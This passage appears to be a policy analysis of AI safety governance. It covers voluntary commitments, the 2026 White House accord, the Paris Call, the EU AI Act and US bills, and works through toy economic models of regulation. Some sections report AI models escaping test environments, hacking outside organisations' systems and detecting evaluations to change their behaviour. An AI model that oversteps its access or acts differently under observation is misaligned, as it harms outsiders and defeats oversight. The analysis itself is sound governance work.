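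The companies were due to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and several did so at about that time. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, wrote from Paris that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had published frameworks, Google DeepMind had updated its own, and OpenAI had reported on its progress towards its commitments. He saw this as a sign that the industry takes such promises seriously. It probably also helped that there was a deadline and that anyone could check whether a company had published its document.

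Each company chose its own thresholds, so a company could keep the Seoul promise in full and still accept a great deal of risk. The number of published frameworks does not show whether they are strict enough.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI, from rules on software that advises judges on sentencing to the voluntary commitments of leading developers. Rost considers the voluntary commitments the weakest in design, although in practice they govern the most capable systems. He judges accountability by whether someone can see what a company does, demand that it justify itself, and impose consequences. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration can do all three. It reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, consults advisory committees in public, and can order a recall.

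A safety framework provides some of the first part but little of the others. Rost made the ratings alone, and he warns that six cases can't show whether oversight weakens because AI becomes more capable or because the companies designed weak rules. He also points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. If so, even an overseer with full access might not know how a model will behave after release.

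### Promises that depend on rivals

Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, after its staff protested against a military project. In early 2025 it withdrew the promise, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified, which would show that voluntary promises are usefully flexible. But he also sees a pattern in which companies make bold promises while the public is watching and quietly retreat when their interests change, often with few consequences.

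Some companies' safety commitments allowed them to weaken their safeguards in response to competitors. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would announce the adjustment. Anthropic's 2024 framework similarly allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the total risk.

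This reasoning can be right for each company and still be bad for all of them, because once one careful company relaxes its rules, the next can point to two lax rivals instead of one.

In the six-firm model, such a clause works well only against firms that have signed. Suppose all six firms promise 6 units of effort, and every promise lapses as soon as one firm falls short. A firm that cuts its effort to 1 gets 30.5 until the others notice, but only 5.5 once they have all cut theirs to 1 as well. It gets 18 by keeping its promise, so the clause is a useful deterrent if the others notice quickly. Han and colleagues' successful developers, who are careful only with partners that have signed, rely on the same kind of condition. Now suppose a seventh firm enters the market, promises nothing and makes 1 unit of effort. If its arrival releases the other six from their promises, total effort falls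 from 37 to 7. The clause doesn't deter the newcomer, which loses nothing it had agreed to.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. This argument is convincing when the danger depends on the boldest company, as in Polborn's model, where a careful player falls behind and protects nobody. It is weaker when each company's product does harm separately, because a good filter on one company's model prevents some attacks whatever its rivals do, although a determined gang may switch to another model.

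Competition can also lead a company to weaken its safety work without changing its written rules or using an exit clause. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that company emails showed executives calling for faster model testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Outsiders learned of this only because the emails reached a newspaper.

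### Restraint in 2026

AI companies nevertheless slowed down several times in 2026. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training has since run without live internet access, and a new central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

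These pauses show that a leading company will interrupt valuable work for safety, but not how much weight it gives to outsiders, because a model that escapes its test environment also endangers its developer. A company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation might have paused too. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action because its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

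Anthropic's restraint is harder to explain by self-interest. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted to improve security and alignment and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Misuse mostly hurts outsiders, such as patients at a hacked hospital, while Anthropic loses sales by withholding the models. This counts against the assumption that a firm weighs only harm to itself, though Anthropic may also have considered lawsuits or future regulation.

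The effect on the wider race seems to be small. The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of a six-week delay. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues, and its competitors can carry on as before. In Gan's model, a single careful lab achieves more, just over a quarter of what a common rule would, but that lab cuts its research to almost nothing for the whole takeoff period.

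The estimate is about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, so it doesn't cover the pause in releases. Better filters on Anthropic's models could protect people from misuse of those models even if the race barely slows. A unilateral promise may therefore do more to prevent everyday misuse than to prevent a catastrophe that any company could cause.

Investors make this restraint harder to maintain. Basu reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put off the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Public shareholders might well have pressed for faster releases. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, and they will also want a return.

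### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures.

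The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" named in some reports appears to be the same agreement. Duball's account uses that name and describes the same meeting, six companies and four points, with almost identical wording on models that hack outside systems.

The companies agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
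2. **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This independent body also assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

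The passage on hacking followed a series of disclosures. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. The victims were outsiders, but the companies still promised to protect them. This is consistent with the externality argument, because the incidents had also brought the companies bad publicity and at least one lawsuit. But the passage shows that companies don't limit their promises to the harm they do one another.

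The accord creates no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

At first the accord had no deadlines. The White House's AI task force agreed some with the six companies on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates:

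| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

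Each company must hire an auditor by the end of December, and by February journalists should be able to find out whether it has. That is more than Wang and colleagues could establish for many of the 2023 commitments. But most of the deadlines are for setting up a process, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies must announce controls for "critical areas" that nobody has defined, and that a company that misses a deadline faces no clear penalty.

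The companies also decide what counts as safe enough. Suppose a company designs a filter to stop nine in ten attempts to get help with a cyberattack. An auditor can confirm that it does, and the board can confirm that it has read the audit. All four layers then work as intended, although the tenth attempt may still lead to an attack on a hospital. A hospital representative might have asked for a better filter, but none of the four layers includes such a person. The Bangladesh Accord, by contrast, gave trade unions seats on its governing board.

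The accord does not limit how fast developers can move, so Gan's model predicts that it would not slow a race between them.

### Who signed what

Six companies signed the accord, compared with the 16 that originally made the 2023 commitments. Five of the six were among those 16, and xAI was the only addition. Most of the 11 that did not sign the accord are not leading developers, but they include Microsoft and Amazon. No Chinese company signed.

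France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted a separate declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

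| Company | White House commitments, 2023 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |

A company's absence matters little as long as the promises are modest. A company that stays out of the Paris Call gains hardly any advantage over one that signs it, because signing requires so little. If the declaration had set a common limit on risk, each absence would have mattered much more, and probably fewer companies would have signed. Barrett's work on treaties suggests the same trade-off between how much an agreement demands and how many join it.

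A shared alert about a serious incident is still useful. If one developer finds that its model can escape from a common type of test environment and alerts its rivals, they can check their own environments the same day. Because they all benefit, companies have good reason to keep a promise to share alerts even if nobody enforces it. Google and Meta could benefit too, but they may miss some alerts by staying out of the Paris Call.

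### The dispute over the accord

Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the agreement as a step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing the most advanced AI unanswered. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was more satisfied. Basu reports his view that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

Trump gave a practical reason for self-regulation, telling reporters that AI models are very complex and hard for somebody from outside to get into. This is a version of Shavell's point that a firm often understands its risks better than a regulator does. Trump said that the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI. But punishing a gang that uses AI to attack a hospital does not penalize the developer for a weak filter, so it gives the developer no added reason to improve the filter.

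Wildeford makes a more detailed case for starting with voluntary commitments. Legislators find it hard to write good rules for a technology whose harms they don't yet understand, and a voluntary trial shows which safety practices work. Airlines adopted many practices through industry associations long before American regulators made them compulsory. Regulators could do the same with external audits of AI if the six companies show that such audits are workable.

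He also argues that voluntary commitments can acquire legal force through the courts. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what comparable companies do. If all six signatories hire external auditors, a developer without one may find it harder to convince a judge that it took reasonable care. The accord could then affect even companies that never signed it. However, if courts usually accept common practice as adequate, they will require only the level of safety that the companies have already chosen, even though they can find a whole industry careless.

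Wheeler, at the Brookings Institution, objects to companies' freedom to define their own oversight. Shortly before the signing, Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* discussed the need to make AI companies take decisions in the public interest. Alex Pascal, who heads a research centre on the internet and society at Harvard, goes further in a remark that Duball quotes. He blames the AI race for unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people" and sees legal liability, regulation and an end to the race as the only remedy.

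The two sides disagree more about what should follow the accord than about its text. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. Wildeford's comparison with aviation is apt if a law follows once the companies have tried out the four layers, because the weak terms would then be a temporary drawback accepted in order to learn what works. Without a law, Wheeler's objection would describe how the United States regulates AI.

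The signs so far are mixed on whether a federal law is coming. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. But *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had 120 days from mid-October to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027, two weeks after the last deadline in the accord. The task force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Companies therefore have some reason to make a good impression this winter, but only a weak reason to expect a strict law. In the six-firm model, a 10% chance of a law raised the most effort that firms would accept from 11 units to only about 12.5.

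Wildeford doubts that AI companies have as much time as airlines did. After a dam failure in Pennsylvania killed 78 people in 1911, engineers learned to build safer dams and the state passed its first dam safety law. He fears that the first major AI failure could leave no chance to pass such a law afterward. He also expects AI to improve so quickly that rules may come too late if they must wait for years of voluntary practice. He concludes that voluntary commitments deserve support as a first step but will probably have to become binding.

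### Not kept, not joined or set too low

A voluntary commitment can fail because companies break it, because important companies never make it, or because it requires too little. These failures have different causes, though critics of AI companies often treat all of them as evidence that self-regulation can't work.

Google's withdrawal of its promise on weapons is the clearest case of a broken commitment. Some of the low scores in Wang and colleagues' study may also reflect broken commitments, though nobody can tell how many. Companies can break promises even when nobody outside the industry is at risk, because a firm that secretly skips its safety work gains an advantage over its rivals. Disclosure, inspection and enforceable contracts can deal with broken promises without requiring the government to decide how safe AI should be.

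Low participation also results mainly from free riding and competition among firms. In the six-firm model, at most three firms joined a stable agreement, however much outsiders stood to lose. Low participation is one step in the externality argument, and binding every firm is a good remedy for it. But binding every firm to the terms of the White House accord would only add signatories without changing those terms.

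The externality argument alone predicts a level of safety that is too low. This failure would remain even if every company signed and complied. The accord fits this prediction in one way, since it lets each company decide how much risk to accept. The Seoul commitments did too, since they required thresholds but let the companies choose them.

This evidence is indirect, because no one knows the right level of AI safety. A better test would compare promises about different harms. If the externality argument is right, companies should promise and do more about harms to themselves than about harms to outsiders. Responsible Care produced roughly that pattern, with fewer accidents but no evidence of less pollution.

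The record of AI companies is less clear so far. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, which they have a strong interest in doing, but that score probably reflects secrecy more than neglect. The accord's most specific promise is to stop models from hacking other people's systems, and Anthropic has held back products to improve its filters against misuse. Both mainly protect outsiders, but the companies could also expect to avoid lawsuits, scandals or a stricter law, so we can't infer from either what companies would do for outsiders who could not cause them any trouble.

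Weak terms can also have an innocent explanation. A company may decline to promise that its filter will stop 99 attacks in 100 because it doesn't know how to measure that, or whether anyone can build such a filter. An official who tried to write the same number into a regulation would then have the same problem.

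## How government targets work and how they fail

The first four steps of the externality argument show that companies will set the level of safety too low, but not that a government will set it well. Officials may misjudge the harm, give in to political pressure or side with the companies they supervise. The case for government targets therefore depends on how large a mistake officials can make before their target is worse than the level companies would choose.

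If all firms in the six-firm model must make the same effort *s*, total welfare is 120*s* − 3*s*². Welfare is 612 at an effort of 6, the best the firms' own agreement can achieve. It peaks at 1,200 at an effort of 20 and falls back to 612 at 34. Any target between 6 and 34 therefore beats a perfect industry agreement, so the government can overshoot the best target by almost 70% and still do better than the firms would on their own.

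That margin disappears if the government overlooks the benefits that outsiders lose through delay. If those lost benefits equal everything outsiders gain from safety, a target of 20 produces a loss of 480 when a gain of 108 was possible.

### From harm to a measurable limit

To set a target, a government has to estimate the harm to outsiders, decide how much of it to tolerate, and express that limit as something an inspector can measure. Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to use a model against hospitals, and each success costs outsiders $5 million. A filter that stops 98% of attempts leaves a loss of $100 million a year. Stopping 99% would save another $50 million a year, so the government should ask for the stricter filter if it adds less than that in annual costs, including the value lost when it refuses legitimate requests. The target would then be to stop 99% of attempts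 in an agreed test.

Nuclear regulators followed the same steps. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death from all other causes, or about one death per two million residents a year. That risk is too small to observe directly, so the commission also uses a benchmark of less than one serious core-damage accident per reactor every 10,000 years, which engineers can calculate.

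Engineers estimate that figure by multiplying the probabilities of each failure in a chain. For example, a plant might lose outside power once in ten years. If its generators then fail one time in a hundred, and the last backup fails one time in ten after that, the core is damaged once in 10,000 years. The method works because engineers have long records of how often generators fail. The commission uses its goals to judge its own rules, not to license individual plants.

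The AI Futures Project's proposed ceiling, which would require each company to incur less than 1% existential risk a month, is far looser. A company at this ceiling for a year would run a risk of about 11%. If even a tenth of that were risk of extinction, everyone's risk of death would be more than 20,000 times what the nuclear goal allows for a reactor's neighbours. At the official value of life that Jones uses, a 1% risk of death costs each American $100,000, while monthly US output is less than $8,000 per person.

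The ceiling also applies to each company separately. Six companies at the limit for a year would together create a risk of about 50%, assuming their risks are independent, so a government that wants to limit the total risk would have to divide one ceiling among them. The proposal could still improve on an unrestrained race. Gan's model borrows a scenario from the same group in which the risk is 75% over 18 months, or about 7% a month on average. Three companies at the ceiling would create a risk of about 3% a month.

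### What the public wants

A government that acts for outsiders needs to know how much risk they would accept. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) cites a finding that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

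These answers are evidence against the idea that regulators would be imposing caution on a reluctant public. Polls can show that people want a stricter limit than companies choose, but not whether a filter should stop 98% or 99% of attacks. The questions left out how much slower progress would be and which treatments would arrive later, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. Someone who wants AI to be "proven safe" might accept a risk of one in a million, or might not have thought of safety as a probability at all.

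### A limit or a price

A government that doesn't know what safety costs can fix the amount of safety and let the cost vary, or fix a price and let the amount vary. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974).

Suppose the government pays each of the six firms 19 for every unit of safety effort. Each unit also saves the firm 1, so it is worth 20 to the firm, which chooses 20 units. If safety turns out to cost twice as much as expected, the firm stops at 10 units, which is the right response because each further unit would cost more than the 20 in losses it prevents. A fixed target of 20 units would make each firm spend 400 to prevent losses of 400, for no net gain.

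A price works well here because every unit of effort prevents the same loss. Now suppose a catastrophe is certain if the firms' total effort falls below 100 units. The price produces 120 units if safety is cheap but only 60 if it is expensive, while a fixed target produces 120 in both cases. Weitzman's general result is that a fixed target is better when the benefit of another unit changes more steeply than its cost, and a price is better when the reverse is true. Uncertainty about the size of the harm doesn't affect the choice unless it is linked to uncertainty about the cost.

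This suggests using different instruments for different AI harms. Preventing one fraud does about as much good whether criminals commit a thousand or ten thousand, so a charge for each fraud that a model assists could work well if investigators can trace them. Loss of control over AI may become irreversible past some point, which favours a fixed ceiling, and a fine due after the catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

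### What binding law requires

As of December 2026, most binding laws on advanced AI require companies to publish and follow their own safety rules but do not specify how safe the result must be.

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have a model withdrawn from the European market. A code of practice describes one way to comply. Developers that sign it define their own levels of risk, explain which levels they consider acceptable, and promise not to proceed with a model whose risk is unacceptable. Companies therefore propose the level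 of safety, but they have to defend it to the Commission, which can reject it. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, comply with it and report critical incidents. A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't prevent weak commitments, because a company can lower its standards if it publishes the new version and explains why. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators agreed to drop the ban.

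CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state, European and industry rules up to June 2026. It finds that modest state bills mirroring industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. In Anthropic's policy essay, Amodei describes the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation. He supported all three but now considers transparency insufficient.

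No federal law sets a level of safety either. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), an executive order of 2 June gives the government voluntary access to some models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. The order also expressly rejects mandatory licensing. Two days later, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act, which also covered topics including workforce development and AI literacy.

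A narrower bill followed on 23 July. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- **Frameworks.** Large developers write, publish and follow their own frameworks, which must meet federal minimum requirements, and pay for an annual audit.
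- **Verification.** The very largest developers also hire a government-licensed verifier, which assesses whether their precautions are good enough.
- **Emergency orders.** The Secretary of Commerce can stop a company from developing, releasing or using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.
- **State law.** States can't impose new duties of their own on the same subjects, which would affect the Californian, New York and Illinois laws.

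Unlike the state laws, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a standard for how safe a model must be. The bill treats precautions as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. This standard counts harm to outsiders, which is an advance on letting each company choose its own. But it can still permit too much risk. A model with benefits worth 100 and an expected harm of 90 would pass, even if a filter costing 5 could reduce the harm to 10.

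The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes many of the harms that outsiders suffer. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. SB 53 uses similar thresholds. A gang that locks one hospital's records would usually do far less damage, so a developer could comply with both the bill and SB 53 without improving the filter that might have stopped the attack.

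| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who decides how safe is safe enough | Can the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | The company, subject to the Commission | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The company | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The company | No |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill | A licensed verifier, for the largest companies | Only if catastrophic risk is imminent |

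The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by 17 September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor. Bills that haven't become law lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Some of the new members want stricter rules, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must survive a presidential veto, and sees this as an opening for a light-touch law.

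### Who should do the checking

Governments have trouble hiring people who understand the newest models. One answer is for governments to set the goal and private organisations to do the technical work.

Clark and Hadfield proposed *regulatory markets* for this purpose in 2019. The government chooses an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies must hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government inspects them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), a later version of the proposal, presents the scheme as a remedy for legislatures' difficulty in turning their aims into technical requirements, and for industry standards that leave value judgements, such as how much risk to accept for faster progress, to people whom voters can't remove. The scheme is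 close to the division of labour that the externality argument supports, in which the public decides how safe to be and specialists work out how to achieve that level of safety.

Thomas prefers a self-regulatory organisation with legal powers, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which governs more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA writes binding rules, inspects its members and can expel them from the industry, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve its rules and can change them. In Thomas's version for AI, Congress would make membership compulsory for leading developers and create an agency to supervise the organisation. Minor changes to tests could take effect at once, and the agency could reverse them for a period afterwards. If a model scored too high on a test of biological danger, its developer would have to pass further tests before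 releasing it.

Compulsory membership would close the rivalry gap, because no developer could gain by staying out. It may not close the outsider gap, because every member company would have a seat on the board, and companies that write the rules will tend to propose the level best for the industry. Thomas proposes adding independent directors, public comment and an agency with the final say. The outsiders' protection would then depend almost entirely on how willing the agency was to demand more than the industry offered.

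The United States would lead the FINRA-style body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026, which would adapt its tests quickly to new models. Rubio-Licht argues that testing is symbolic unless evaluators have leverage over a company that fails. Amodei's proposal would provide that leverage by letting the government block dangerous releases. Under his proposal, an outside body would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei compares the system to the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, but he would also accept licensed private evaluators, and he wants safeguards against political favouritism.

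Private evaluators may not be ready for this role. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the checking at first because no independent private market exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that with only about five leading labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. It also criticises a proposed federal framework in which the government tests models before release but can't block them, and developers may release a model if the tests aren't finished by a deadline. An understaffed agency could miss that deadline, allowing models to be released before testing is complete.

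### Two warnings from aviation and finance

Clark and Hadfield cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the credit rating agencies as cases in which private checking under public authority failed.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. The one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures already applied to aircraft, but Boeing had classed a fault in this system as less serious, assuming that pilots would correct it within seconds. Boeing therefore let the system rely on a single sensor. The very strict target gave little protection because the company made the assumption that decided whether it applied. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a committee of the House of Representatives criticised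 Boeing, the FAA and the conflicts of interest among these employees.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Regulators relied on their ratings to decide how much capital a bank needed, although the companies that issued bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them. An agency that gave a harsh rating could lose business to a rival. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

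The FRONTIER Act could recreate this problem, because each developer hires its own verifier. Only half a dozen developers may be large enough to need one, so a verifier that upset a single client could lose a large part of its income. The bill tries to counter this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the industry and by having Congress's auditors report every year on the verifiers' independence.

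An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a stronger remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. A regulator could assign AI verifiers in the same way and charge developers a fee to pay for them.

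How a government rewards private regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models regulators that can check companies thoroughly or carelessly. Suppose thorough checking costs 1 more than careless checking, and the government pays a regulator 2 for each unsafe company it catches. Companies can see how thorough their regulator is, and many will behave safely if it is thorough. But a thorough regulator whose companies are all safe catches nobody and loses 1, so it stops checking properly and the companies become reckless again.

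Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government discovers that they missed something. A thorough regulator then earns 2 − 1 = 1 even when every company is safe, while a careless one earns nothing if the government discovers its failures. Similarly, under one clause of the FRONTIER Act, a verifier loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer ignored. But the government must be able to discover such failures, so it still needs its own technical experts.

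### Weak rules that lower safety

A safety requirement can make a product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a case where a developer builds a general-purpose system and a specialist adapts it, for instance for hospitals. Both invest in safety and performance, and they share the revenue.

A simpler example, with safety alone, shows how this effect arises. Suppose each company earns 10 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and making *s* units costs a company *s*²/2. Each company then makes 10 units, so the product has 20 and each company's profit is 150. Now suppose the government requires the specialist to sell a product with at least 18 units. The developer can stop working on safety, because the specialist must then supply all 18 units. Safety falls from 20 units to 18, the developer's profit rises to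 180 and the specialist's falls to 18.

If the government instead requires 12 units from the developer and 24 in the finished product, each company makes 12 units and earns 168. Both are better off than without regulation, because neither can leave the work to the other. Laufer and colleagues prove that both effects occur in a broad class of such games. Backfiring happens only when the requirement is no higher than the level companies would reach anyway, and never when the rule applies to the developer alone.

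The state laws and the FRONTIER Act mainly bind the developers of general-purpose models, so this failure is unlikely under them. It is more relevant to governments that want to regulate only the uses of AI and not its development.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a more detailed model in which one developer supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots may give bad legal advice. In this model, minimum safety levels raise safety investment rather than backfiring, whether they apply to the developer or to the businesses. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost assumptions and to their leaving out bargaining and competition among the businesses.

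Tsoy also finds that competition generally makes the businesses invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with a more reliable chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from the others. For faults like these, an agreement among the businesses could reduce safety. The developer, by contrast, may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its work. Strict rules reduce profits and could slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer out of the market.

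Neither model has been tested on real companies, and neither is enough to decide how strict a target should be. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and counts only accidents that cost the businesses money, through lost reputation or fines. A safety level that drives a developer out of the travel market may look excessive in that model but be right for a system that also helps criminals.

### Rules that are too strict

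Bova and colleagues find that regulatory markets can also slow companies down when the danger is small and skipping precautions saves a lot of time. Governments can't easily avoid this, since they learn how dangerous a technology is only after companies have come to depend on it. In the model, regulatory markets balanced the two kinds of mistake under this uncertainty better than direct government regulation did. But what society prefers in this model, as in Han and colleagues' earlier one, is based only on the companies' payoffs. Bova and colleagues accept that large externalities are a reason to put more weight on reducing risk.

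Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He supported transparency laws first so that the evidence they produced could guide stricter ones. Learning this way is sensible if the danger develops slowly enough, but he now worries that policy is at least a year behind the technology.

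A target can also be easy to revise. The FRONTIER Act tells officials to review its minimum requirements every year and, every two years, the amounts of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law. But officials may only raise those amounts, not lower them. If better algorithms let a company build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

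### Capture by established companies

An industry can come to control its regulator and use it against competitors. OpenAI has endorsed the third-party reviews that the FRONTIER Act would require, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A large company can afford such reviews more easily than a small one, so OpenAI's support does not prove that it is acting in the public interest.

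The bill is less likely to exclude small rivals because its verification rules apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Thomas adds that building a leading model already costs billions, so the cost of compliance would hardly keep anyone out.

Companies can also use their influence to keep the required level of safety low, which is harder to notice because no competitor is shut out of the market. The bill requires frameworks to take account of widely accepted industry practice. If all the leading developers settle for a filter that stops nine attempts in ten, an official who asks for 99 in 100 will have to argue against the whole industry. CSIS found that the successful state bills mirrored existing practice. This could reflect the same kind of influence, or legislators' caution about a technology they did not understand.

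Financial regulation offers some evidence that governments can correct capture after it happens. Thomas recounts that after a 1994 scandal over the prices stock dealers quoted, the SEC required more diverse boards, including seats for the public. An AI regulator could reserve such seats from the start. AI companies already lobby legislators in private, so leaving them alone would not remove their influence.

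### Targets that nobody can measure

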